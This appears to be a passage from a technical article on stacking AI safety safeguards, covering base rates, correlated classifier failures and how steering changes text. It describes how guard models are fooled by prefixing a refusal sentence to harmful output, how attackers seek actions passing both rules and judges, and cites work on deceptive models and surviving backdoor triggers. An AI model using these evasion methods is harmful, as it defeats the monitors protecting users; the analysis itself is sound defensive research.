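Many test sets contain similar numbers of harmful and harmless cases. On a test set with 1,000 of each, the invented classifier would produce 900 correct flags and one false alarm, a precision of 99.9%. The same classifier has a precision of 47.4% on the service's unsteered traffic.

Balanced test sets also hide large differences between classifiers. Another classifier might catch 90% of harmful responses but have a false-alarm rate of 0.9% instead of 0.1%. Its precision on the balanced set would be 99.0%, nearly as good as the first classifier's. On real traffic, it would raise almost 9,000 false alarms per million responses, and its precision would be 9% without steering and 2% with it.

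A developer can convert a published precision figure to one for real traffic if the paper gives the mix of cases. On a balanced set, precision expressed as odds equals Se ÷ F, which is 100 to 1 for the weaker classifier. Multiplying that by the odds of harm in real traffic, 1 to 999, gives odds of about 1 to 10, or a precision of about 9%.

The conversion works only if the harmless test cases resemble ordinary traffic. Deliberately tricky cases make the false-alarm rate look higher than it would be in use, and very easy ones make it look lower. A set with 1,000 harmless cases is also too small to measure a rate of 0.1%, because it has a 37% chance of producing no false alarms, which would make the calculated precision 100%.

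### Base rates in deployment

OpenAI has published some of the most detailed figures on how often deployed models produce disallowed text. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used AI graders to label responses in ChatGPT traffic. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, they sampled about 700,000 conversations from March 2026. They excluded enterprise, API and coding-agent traffic, temporary chats and conversations with attachments.

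The table compares those rates with OpenAI's results on "challenging prompts", which OpenAI selected because they had caused bad behaviour before. The last column shows the precision the invented classifier would have if it looked for that category alone.

| Category | Disallowed responses per 100,000 in production | Unsafe responses to challenging prompts | Precision of the invented classifier |
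|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 6.7% | 50% |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 21.0% | 36% |
| Hate | 39.0 | 5.7% | 26% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 2.9% | 13% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 0.0% | 9% |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 1.3% | 3% |

The running example's base rate of 0.1%, or 100 per 100,000, is close to the rate for sexual content and far above the rate for self-harm. No single factor converts the challenging-prompt results into production rates, because the harassment rate was about 330 times higher on challenging prompts than in production, the sexual-content rate was about 60 times higher, and non-violent wrongdoing appeared only in production.

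These production rates are closer to residual base rates than to base rates before safeguards. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) explain in a companion post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, that OpenAI measured them with its full set of safeguards running. A developer who treated them as rates before safeguards and multiplied them by a steering failure rate could count the same protection twice.

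Base rates also change as models and users change. The rate of hateful responses rose from 11.4 per 100,000 with GPT-5 to 38.0 with GPT-5.1, fell to 17.8 with GPT-5.2 and rose again to 39.0 with GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next.

A developer without production data can get a rough estimate of the base rate from public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, had newer models rewrite the final response, and graded the results. On average, their estimates were within a factor of about three of the production rates, although the conversations were two to three years old. The estimates were much less accurate for problems that arise mainly when models use tools. In a sample of this size, a problem has to occur in about 3 of every 100,000 responses to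 have a 95% chance of appearing even once.

### Estimating the base rate from the flag rate

A service that already runs a classifier knows its flag rate, the share of responses that it flags. The Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening, works back from that to the base rate. The flag rate p is the sum of correct flags and false alarms:

p = Se × π + F × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives

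π = (p − F) ÷ (Se − F)

Researchers now use this formula to correct the verdicts of AI judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes estimating Se and F from a calibration set (a sample of cases with known answers). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the resulting statistical error.

Without steering, the invented service has a flag rate of 0.1899%. Subtracting the false-alarm rate of 0.1% leaves 0.0899%, and dividing that by 0.899 gives the correct base rate of 0.1%. But the estimate is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate.

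| Assumed false-alarm rate | Estimated base rate without steering | Estimated residual base rate with steering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| 0.10% (the true rate) | 0.10% | 0.02% |
| 0.15% | 0.04% | below zero |

A negative estimate means the assumed false alarms alone would outnumber the observed flags. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers raise similar points, set such estimates to zero. The AI judge misclassified three of the 94 dissimilar pairs of comments in the paper's calibration set. A set that size may be adequate for something common, but it is too small to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 0.10% from 0.15%. Measuring a 0.1% rate to within 0.01 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 380,000 harmless responses.

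*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the test is weak, because the denominator Se − F is then close to zero. The invented classifier is strong, with a denominator of 0.899, but the numerator is a problem because it subtracts one tiny number from another of nearly the same size. Any very rare kind of harm will cause this problem, even with a good classifier.

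The graders that produced the OpenAI figures could have the same weakness. Williams and colleagues report the rates as measured by the graders, which they acknowledge may be imperfect. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would add 10 cases per 100,000, which is most of the measured rate for violent wrongdoing.

### What a low flag rate leaves out

A system's flag rate limits how high its false-alarm rate can be, because every false alarm is a flag. The newer system from Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of production traffic, so its false-alarm rate on that traffic can't be noticeably higher than 0.05%.

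The flag rate doesn't limit how many harmful responses a classifier can miss. A classifier that never flags anything raises no false alarms but misses every harmful response. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that flagged nothing in one batch of conversations from a deployed transaction agent. The Rogan–Gladen correction can't recover the true rate of faults from zero flags.

A fall in the flag rate after a developer turns on steering is just as ambiguous. In the invented service, flags drop from 1,899 to about 1,180 because steering prevents 800 harmful responses. The drop would be the same if steering prevented none of them and instead reworded the harmful responses so that the classifier caught 180 of the 1,000. The service would then have 820 leaks instead of 20. Someone has to label a sample of the responses the classifier passed to tell these cases apart.

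### Responses, conversations and users

All the rates so far are per response. Suppose the million responses come from 200,000 conversations of five responses each. The base rate per response is still 0.1%, but the share of conversations that contain harm depends on how the 1,000 harmful responses are distributed. It is 0.5% if each one occurs in a separate conversation and 0.1% if they fill 200 conversations.

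A base rate can change a lot depending on the unit counted. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages and among 0.07% of the users active in a given week. These figures describe users' circumstances, not harmful answers, but anyone comparing base rates across companies also needs to check the unit.

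The error rates must use the same unit as the base rate. If errors are independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per response becomes about 0.5% per five-response conversation. *Catching One in Five* had to combine a flag rate per turn with a sensitivity measured on patterns of faults, so it presents its corrected figures only as a rough illustration. Some harm is also hard to assign to a single response. In a separate post about sensitive conversations, OpenAI says that signs of risk can be "spread across messages".

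### Repeated attempts

The invented service leaks 20 of every 1,000 responses that would be harmful without safeguards, so a harmful attempt succeeds 2% of the time. A user who keeps trying has a better chance. If attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in 50 is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64%

Real attempts aren't independent. Some requests are easier to get past the safeguards than others, which lowers the chance that a given user succeeds at least once. In an extreme case, 2% of users have a request that always leaks and the rest have one that never does. The average is still 2% per attempt, but only 2% of users succeed, however often they try. If the chance varies between users but stays constant for each user, the share who succeed at least once in 50 attempts is below the 64% that independent attempts would give. The expected number of leaks is still one per 50 attempts,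 but a few users account for more of them.

Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker can see which attempts came closest, change the wording and reuse whatever works. The chance of success may therefore rise with each attempt. A leak rate measured on a fixed list of prompts doesn't capture this.

Suspending accounts can stop an attacker early. In the running example, 80% of harmful attempts end at the steering stage, 18% lead to a flag and 2% leak. If the service suspends an account at its third flag and attempts are independent, an attacker who keeps trying has a 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, chance of getting a leak before the suspension. The chance would be the same without steering, because the classifier would still miss one in ten of the harmful responses it checks. With steering, though, the attacker needs about five times as many attempts, which takes longer and gives the service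 more chances to notice. An attacker who can open new accounts avoids the limit.

### Steering for other purposes

Developers also steer models for reasons unrelated to safety, such as changing their personality, and this can raise the base rate of harmful answers. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested such steering on six open models with 100 harmful prompts. It raised the share of harmful answers by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50, depending on the trait, the model and the kind of prompt.

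The largest changes came with simple jailbreaks. On plain harmful prompts, the change was typically under 15 percentage points, but one model went from 4% harmful answers to 42%. In the two cases that Li and colleagues examined, steering that increased harmful answers also reduced refusals of harmless prompts, and steering that reduced harmful answers increased those refusals. A developer who checked only for unnecessary refusals could therefore mistake a loss of safety for an improvement.

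If 4% of harmful requests produced harmful responses, the invented service's 1,000 harmful responses would come from 25,000 harmful requests. At 42%, the same requests would produce 10,500 harmful responses. With no safety steering and an unchanged classifier, the share of correct flags would rise from 47% to 91%, so reviewers would find the flags more reliable even though leaks had risen from 100 to 1,050.

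## When both stages fail on the same cases

Whatever makes a harmful response hard for steering to prevent may also make it hard for the classifier to detect. In the running example, 200 harmful responses get past steering. If the classifier misses 10% of them, which is its general miss rate, the service leaks 20. If it misses 40% of them, the service leaks 80, although neither stage's own error rate has changed.

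### Conditional independence and phi

The calculations so far assume conditional independence, which means that the two stages' errors are independent among harmful cases and, separately, among harmless cases, but not across all traffic. Two good classifiers agree on nearly all traffic because both pass harmless text and flag harmful text, and this agreement causes no errors. The number of leaks depends on how often both miss the same harmful case.

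For steering and a classifier, take the 1,000 requests that produce harm without safeguards. A developer could record two things about each request: whether steering fails to prevent the harm, and whether the classifier misses the unsteered answer. Phi (φ) is the correlation between these two records. If an answer that steering fails to prevent stays as it was, the classifier's verdict on it also stays the same. The share of harmful cases that get past both stages is then exactly

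joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ is the steering failure rate and p₂ is the classifier's miss rate. The product p₁p₂ is the joint miss rate under independence, and the rest of the formula adds the effect of shared errors. The joint miss rate can't exceed the smaller of p₁ and p₂, because every joint miss is a failure of both stages.

In the running example, p₁p₂ is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 and the square root is 0.12. If phi is 0.5, the joint miss rate is 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.08, or 80 leaks.

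| Phi | Leaks | Conditional miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| −0.17 | 0 | 0% |
| 0 | 20 | 10% |
| 0.25 | 50 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 40% |
| 0.67 | 100 | 50% |

Phi can't reach 1 in this example. Steering fails on 200 requests and the classifier misses only 100, so the two records must differ on at least 100 requests. If p is the smaller of two miss rates and q the larger, the highest possible value is

maximum phi = √(p(1 − q) ÷ (q(1 − p)))

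This gives √(0.1 × 0.8 ÷ (0.2 × 0.9)), or 0.67, so a phi of 0.5 here is three-quarters of the way from independence to the worst case.

In the worst case, steering fails on every response that the classifier misses. The service then has 100 leaks, as many as with the classifier alone, and steering still spoils 4,995 harmless answers. If steering prevents any of those leaks, both stages contribute. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) point out in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that correlation shrinks the gain from another layer but doesn't remove it, provided the new layer blocks something that the existing one lets through.

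A developer can't calculate phi from the two stages' separate error rates. Fanshawe and colleagues describe the same problem in medicine, where researchers often study each test separately. When no joint data exist, they suggest repeating the calculation with low, moderate and high correlations, as in the table above.

### Why safeguards built separately can fail together

Engineers met this problem decades ago, when they tried to make critical software safer by running several versions of a program and using the majority's output. They hoped that versions written by separate teams would fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that separate development doesn't guarantee independent failures.

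Their model gives each input x a difficulty θ(x), the share of all possible programmers whose programs would fail on it. If two programmers are picked at random, the chance that both programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs,

joint failure rate = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term after the second equals sign is the rate of joint failure that independence predicts, and the variance is the excess over that rate. The excess is zero only if all inputs that occur in practice are equally difficult. Otherwise, even programs written independently tend to fail together on the hard inputs.

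Steering and a classifier work in different ways, so a request may be hard for one and easy for the other. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses a version of the model with two difficulty functions, building on work by Littlewood and Miller on programs developed by different methods. Let s(x) be the probability that steering fails on harmful request x, and c(x) the probability that the classifier misses the answer. If the two fail independently on any given request, the probability that both fail is s(x) × c(x). The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so

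joint miss rate = mean of s × mean of c + covariance of s and c

Suppose 200 of the service's 1,000 harmful requests are hard and 800 are easy. Steering fails on 60% of the hard ones and 10% of the easy ones, or 20% overall. The classifier misses 40% of the hard ones and 2.5% of the easy ones, or 10% overall. Steering therefore lets through 120 hard requests and 80 easy ones. The classifier misses 48 of those 120 and 2 of those 80, so 50 requests leak.

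The product of the two mean miss rates is 0.02, and the covariance between the stages' misses is 0.03, a phi coefficient of 0.25. In this example, the misses are correlated only because some requests are harder for both stages. Hard requests make up a fifth of all harmful requests but three-fifths of those that still produce harmful outputs after steering and so reach the classifier.

The covariance can also be negative. Suppose steering often fails on role-play requests, but the resulting answers are so openly harmful that the classifier rarely misses them. If steering fails on 60% of 200 role-play requests and 10% of the other 800, while the classifier misses 2% and 12% respectively, the averages are again 20% and 10%. The service now has 12 leaks instead of the 20 that independence predicts. Littlewood and Miller showed that deliberately different methods can produce a negative covariance.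 But as Ghanem notes, the covariance can't be negative if a single underlying difficulty makes both stages more likely to fail.

Ghanem also proposes dividing the observed joint failure rate by the rate expected if the failures were independent. In the running example, this ratio is 4 when phi is 0.5, because there are 80 leaks instead of 20. Equivalently, the classifier misses 40% of the cases where steering fails, which is four times its general miss rate.

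### Experiments with independently written programs

In the classic test of independence, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked students at two universities to write a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students received the same specification and weren't allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each of the 27 resulting programs passed 200 random tests before entering the experiment.

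Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same one million random cases. Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct results in more than 99.9% of cases. If all 27 had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 cases. The actual number was 1,255, and on two cases eight programs failed at once. A shared course or teacher doesn't explain this, since the common faults found in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities.

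One of these faults was in a check for whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two possibilities. This mistake caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. For these failures alone, phi is only 0.40, even though the overlap is as large as it can be. A phi value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the maximum that the two failure counts allow.

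Knight and Leveson concluded that using several versions of a program may improve reliability less than it would if the versions failed independently, but they didn't rule the method out. Some of the method's supporters still attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about the work.

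In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They tested 48 programs, written in three programming languages by agents running models from several companies. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. Many programs made the same mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them. Programs with identical failures often came from different agents and used different languages.

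Combining the programs still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every group of three and took a majority vote, which cut the average number of failures from 387 per program to 131 per group. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times. Voting works well against one bad program, but it can't correct a mistake that two of the three share.

### Rules and judges that check agent actions

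Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the errors shared by five safeguards for AI agents, which run commands and use other software. Yang tested the safeguards on 1,119 proposed actions labelled in advance, including 560 that should be blocked. One safeguard was a set of 174 rules that search an action's text for dangerous patterns. The other four were language models acting as judges: GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus.

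The table shows how often two pairs let the same dangerous action through.

| Pair | Separate miss rates | Joint miss rate if independent | Actual joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

Opus missed 59 dangerous actions. The rules missed 12% of those 59, slightly less than their general miss rate of 13.4%. Haiku missed 49% of them, almost five times its general rate of 10.5%. A developer who knew only the general rates would probably choose Haiku to pair with Opus, and would end up with four times as many joint misses as with the rules.

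These figures give a phi of about −0.02 for the rules and Opus, and 0.43 for the two judges. The running example would have 18 leaks if its two stages had the first correlation, and 72 if they had the second.

Yang converts joint miss rates into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent layers that would produce the same joint miss rate, if each had the average miss rate of the real ones. The average is geometric, so for two layers it is the square root of p₁p₂. Calling it g,

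multiplication-equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(g)

If two layers each have a 10% miss rate and their misses are independent, their joint miss rate is 1% and the formula gives 2. If they always miss the same cases, the joint miss rate is 10% and the formula gives 1. By this measure, Haiku and Opus together are equivalent to 1.32 independent layers, and the rules and Opus to 2.06.

When the two stages have different miss rates, even complete overlap between their misses gives a value above 1, so Yang reports that minimum alongside each result. In the running example, the minimum is 1.18, and the two stages are equivalent to 1.29 layers at a phi of 0.5.

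Any two judges together were worth between 1.21 and 1.57 layers, while the rules plus any one judge were worth between 1.80 and 2.13. Using judges from different companies made little difference. Yang tested a fifth judge, from DeepSeek, on two of the three sets of actions, and pairing it with the other judges was worth only 1.31 to 1.43 layers.

Individual miss rates were much less stable. Sonnet missed 17.0% of dangerous actions in the main test but 3.8% when Yang repeated the test with an older version and a slightly different procedure. The rules still combined better with judges than judges did with each other. This suggests that the kind of mechanism may predict shared errors better than the error rates of a particular model version do.

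The difficulty model could explain much of the overlap between judges, but how much is unclear from the data. Yang scored each action's difficulty by how many of the other safeguards got it wrong. Difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on which safeguards went into the score and how the study counted misses. The rest could come from something the judges have in common, or from difficulty the score didn't capture.

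### How much a new layer adds

Yang also tested whether a safeguard's own miss rate predicts how much it adds to other safeguards. For each of the four possible trios of judges, Yang added another layer and counted the dangerous actions that the trio missed and the new layer caught. The totals below cover all four trios, so the same action can count more than once. The judges and the rules could also return "review", which passes the decision to a person. The last two columns show the results with "review" counted as a catch or as a miss.

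| Layer added to three judges | Its own miss rate, with "review" as a miss | New catches, with "review" as a catch | New catches, with "review" as a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 13.9% | 31 | 86 |
| Rules with an extra pack for cloud systems | 11.1% | 31 | 86 |
| A fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 21 | 22 |
| A crude list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 2 | 9 |

The extra pack reduced the rules' own miss rate by a fifth but added nothing to the combination. On the set of cloud-system actions, all four judges had already caught every action that the pack newly caught. The few verdicts it changed elsewhere were not on actions that a trio of judges had let through. The crude list missed most dangerous actions but caught a few that the judges didn't. These results show that a better score for one layer can leave the whole system no safer, but they come from one pack and fewer than 20 newly caught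 actions, so they don't show that extra rules are generally useless.

The same could happen in the running example. When phi is 0.5, the classifier misses 100 of the 1,000 unsteered harmful answers, and steering would prevent 20 of those. If a developer retrained the classifier to catch just those 20, its miss rate would fall from 10% to 8%, but the service would still have 80 leaks. If it learned to catch 20 of the other 80 instead, its miss rate would fall by the same amount and leaks would drop to 60.

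Improvements to a single layer may tend toward less useful fixes, because the easiest errors to fix are often ones that another layer already catches. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off in programs that run side by side, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions' remaining failures more alike.

Five of Yang's conclusions changed depending on whether "review" counted as a catch or a miss, and each time GPT-5.5 looked better when "review" counted as a catch. GPT-5.5 answered "review" for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, far more often than the other judges. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those answers counted as catches and 9.8% if they counted as misses. When Yang added it to the three Claude judges, the group caught 21 more dangerous actions if "review" counted as a catch, but GPT-5.5 had blocked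 only 13 of them and answered "review" for the other 8.

The right choice depends on whether a person will review the action before it runs. The same choice arises with output classifiers that have a middle label. If a service delivers responses that Qwen3Guard labels "controversial", for example, it should count the harmful ones among them as misses when it calculates phi.

### How far these results apply to steering

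Yang's study didn't involve steering, so it can't give a value of phi for steering and a classifier, but it does suggest which combinations are riskier. A steering detector and a probe that both read the same model's activations may rely on similar signs of harm, which would make them more like two judges. A rule that matches the names of particular chemicals has less in common with steering, so that pair may behave more like the rules and a judge. Both comparisons are guesses until someone measures the joint errors.

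Even for the rules and judges, Yang found no detectable correlation but couldn't establish independence. The rules and Opus shared only seven misses, which is compatible with a true joint miss rate of about 0.5% to 2.6%. Independence is even harder to establish when failures are rarer. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence in software that must almost never fail.

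The results also depend on the actions tested, and all three sets came from the project that developed the rules. On the cloud set, which covers subjects the rules weren't written for, the rules missed 52.9% of dangerous actions. A layer that misses this many can add little protection, even if its errors are independent of a judge's.

Yang then tested the safeguards on a set of risky code snippets from another team. Every safeguard missed most of them, and the advantage of mixing rules with judges shrank. On a scale where 0 is complete overlap and 1 is independence, the score for the rules and a judge fell from 0.86–1.10 in the main test to 0.43–0.49. Two judges scored 0.08–0.33 in the main test and 0.11–0.19 on the new set. All these figures count "review" as a miss.

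The study measured the low joint miss rate for rules and judges on a fixed collection of actions, and nobody in it was trying to defeat the safeguards. An attacker would search specifically for actions that get past both. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, then look for wording that also gets it past the judge.

### Overlapping false alarms

Shared errors have the opposite effect on harmless requests. The more the false alarms overlap, the fewer harmless requests fail in total.

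The overlap can be large. In an example from Fanshawe and colleagues, patients with symptoms took the same stool test for colorectal cancer twice. Of the 1,299 patients without cancer, 129 tested positive the first time and 111 the second time. If the false alarms had been independent, about 11 patients would have tested positive both times, but 63 did. Under the either-stage rule, doctors would investigate 177 people unnecessarily, rather than the roughly 229 expected with independent errors.

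The same patients also show the drawback. Ten had cancer, and the first test missed one of them. The second test missed the same person, though it would have had a 90% chance of catching the cancer if the errors had been independent. One person is too few to measure a correlation, but it makes sense that repeating a test would often repeat its mistakes.

In the running example, complete overlap between the two stages' errors on harmless cases would cut needless losses from about 5,989 to 4,995. Phi for those cases would then be 0.45, the maximum possible with these two error rates.

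Diversity between the stages therefore reduces leaks but increases needless losses. If the stages' errors are independent on both harmful and harmless requests, the pair has 20 leaks, compared with 100 if the errors overlap as much as possible. But the independent pair also has about 994 more needless losses, or roughly 12 for each leak it prevents.

The two stages' errors can be correlated differently on harmless requests than on harmful ones. Both stages might raise false alarms on a nurse's question about overdoses, yet miss quite different harmful requests. A pair like that would be ideal, because few harmful requests would get past both stages and the false alarms would fall on the same users. A developer who measured only one correlation across all traffic couldn't identify such a pair.

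These effects reverse when two classifiers follow the confirmation rule. Shared false alarms then cause more needless blocks. Shared misses reduce leaks, because a response leaks if either classifier misses it, and two misses on the same response produce only one leak.

### Whether alignment techniques share failure modes

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same reasoning to preventing catastrophes from highly capable AI. They imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the techniques add nothing.

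Even a rare shared weakness can cause most of the joint failures. Suppose some condition arises 1% of the time and defeats all ten techniques, and that their other failures are independent. The joint failure rate is then about 1%, a hundred million times the rate under full independence, and adding more techniques with the same weakness won't lower it. In the running example, if 10 harmful requests defeated every stage, at least 10 would leak however many stages the developer added.

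Dung and Mai assessed seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the techniques fit easily into current training: learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and having a weaker model supervise a stronger one. Dung and Mai judged that these three share nearly all their weaknesses. For example, all three could fail if a model learns early in training to pretend to share its developers' goals, or if checking an answer is no easier than producing one.

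Dung and Mai judged representation engineering, the family of methods that includes activation steering, vulnerable to only two of the seven conditions: early deception and training that generalises in dangerous ways. They suggest combining it with debate, in which two AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. Debate has more weaknesses, but the only one both methods clearly share is dangerous generalisation. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether debate works in practice or whether the two methods are compatible.

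This analysis gives a reason to look for shared failures, but it doesn't measure any. Dung and Mai used argument to decide which techniques have which weaknesses, and they describe the work as highly exploratory. Two techniques may also share a weakness without failing on the same cases. For instance, steering and a classifier might both do badly on role-play but fail on different role-play requests. The analysis mainly covers methods that shape how a model behaves and leaves out monitoring, so it has no direct result for output classifiers.

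To test whether two techniques tend to fail on the same cases, researchers would have to create one of the conditions suspected of causing shared failure, apply both techniques to the same cases, and compare the joint failure rate with the product of the separate rates. A joint rate much higher than that product would support the claim of shared failure for that pair and condition, while a rate near or below it would count against the claim.

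Dung and Mai cite a related experiment. Researchers gave a model a hidden trigger that made it misbehave, then applied several standard safety-training methods, which together failed to remove the behaviour. This shows that different methods can fail on the same problem, but not how often that would happen in a model that nobody had deliberately sabotaged.

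## How steering changes the text the classifier judges

Steering that fails to stop a harmful answer may still reword it, shorten it or put an apology in front of it, which can change whether the classifier catches it. The joint-miss formula doesn't account for such changes in the 200 harmful responses that get past steering.

### Interaction and correlation

Two stages have correlated errors if they tend to fail on the same cases when both judge the same input. They interact if the first stage changes the second stage's input. Steering and a classifier can have correlated errors and also interact.

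Suppose a developer runs the classifier on two versions of the 200 answers, one written without steering and one written with it.

| Which miss rate the developer uses | Miss rate | Leaks among the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| The general rate for unsteered harmful answers | 10% | 20 |
| The rate for these 200 answers, written without steering | 25% | 50 |
| The rate for these 200 answers, written with steering | 40% | 80 |

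Correlation adds 30 leaks here, because the requests that defeat steering are also harder for the classifier. Interaction adds another 30, because steering makes the answers harder to recognise. A developer who calculated phi from unsteered answers would get 0.25 and predict 50 leaks.

Steering can change the classifier's miss rate in at least four ways, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| What steering changes | Evidence |
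|---|---|
| The wording around the harmful content | Measured misses, mostly on text that researchers edited themselves |
| How fully the answer complies | Examples from steered models, without a classifier's miss rate |
| Which kinds of harm remain | Human ratings of flagged text from a small 2021 model |
| The activations that a probe reads | Measured shifts in activations, but not the extra misses that safety steering causes |

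### Refusals followed by harmful content

Some steered answers begin like a refusal and then comply, as Bosco and Srinivasan saw with role-play jailbreaks on Falcon-Mamba. Their counts imply that at least 29 of the 60 harmful answers opened with a disclaimer. The pattern can also appear without steering. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) examined a coding model fine-tuned on harmful data. In one band of initial refusal strength, nine of ten answers began with a refusal and then gave harmful content.

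Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, tested whether guard models catch such answers. They inserted one of three refusal sentences into harmful responses and changed nothing else. For comparison, they did the same with three control sentences, such as "The capital of France is Paris." The table shows results for 282 harmful responses with the sentence at the start. A response counts as newly missed if the guard flagged the original but passed it with at least one of the three sentences.

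| Guard model | Missed originally | Newly missed, refusal sentences | Newly missed, control sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 32.6% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 25.9% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 24.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 35.8% | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 37.6% | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 23.4% | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 18.8% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
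| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 28.7% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 35.1% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard's 37.7% is a share of all the harmful responses, including those it had already missed. This equals 56% of the responses it had flagged. A single sentence, "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request," produced the whole effect and could have raised the miss rate from about 33% to about 70%.

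The likely cause is the training data. Developers often have a safety-trained model write the safe responses and an unrestricted model write the harmful ones, so the data almost never includes a refusal followed by harmful content. WildGuard's training set contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labeled "unharmful". The effect was stronger when the refusal was more complete. "I cannot" alone flipped 4.6% of verdicts, and the fragment "fulfill your request" flipped none.

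The two Nemotron guards were trained on data with more varied safe responses, including offers of other help and explanations of the harm. Refusal sentences affected them only slightly more than control sentences did. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since the guards differ in other ways too.

In the running example, suppose half of the 200 remaining harmful responses open with a refusal, and that this makes the classifier miss 56% of those it would otherwise have flagged. It then misses about 60 of those 100 and 10 of the other 100, for about 70 leaks instead of 20. This shows how large the effect could be, but it isn't an estimate for any real steering method, because Feng and colleagues inserted the sentences themselves and tested no steered outputs. A steered model that starts with a refusal may also go on to write something vaguer and less harmful than it otherwise would.

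Feng and colleagues also repaired seven of the guards by switching off the internal components most closely tied to the error, which made up between 0.7% and 8.6% of the total. The average share of newly missed responses fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. The repair used only examples with the refusal at the start, but it also reduced the average failure rate for refusals in the middle or at the end.

The repair also increased false alarms. WildGuard's published recall and F1 imply that its false alarms rose from about 29 to 47 among 1,406 harmless responses, or from 2.1% to 3.3%. The average F1 score barely changed, so it doesn't show this increase. Many of those harmless responses were refusals of harmful prompts, so these rates don't describe ordinary traffic.

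In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) found similarly large differences among eight automatic judges when they put a refusal and a "hypothetically" framing before harmful replies. GPT-4o-mini then passed 19.9% of the replies it had previously flagged, Llama Guard 4 passed 8.3%, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b passed 0.3%. Judging each reply three times and taking the majority only lowered GPT-4o-mini's rate to 18.2%. A grading prompt with instructions to ignore tone and judge only content cut it to 1.7%.

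The same weakness can distort measurements of steering. Developers often use an automatic judge to count the harmful answers that remain after steering. If the judge marks harmful answers as safe because they open with a refusal, the measured failure rate of steering will be too low. If the service's classifier has the same weakness, those answers reach users, and neither the judge nor the classifier counts them as harmful.

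WildGuard rated CARE's answers as safer than the Qwen judge did, possibly in part because the best version of CARE restarts a flagged passage with an apology, the kind of wording that misleads WildGuard. This is only a guess, because the judges could also have disagreed about what counts as harmful.

### Partial answers and changes of style

When steering makes an answer less complete, someone has to decide whether it still counts as harmful. Under the rules in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a disclaimer followed by the requested details counts as compliance. A vague answer with no real content counts as a refusal, and so does an answer that stays on the harmful topic but contains nothing usable.

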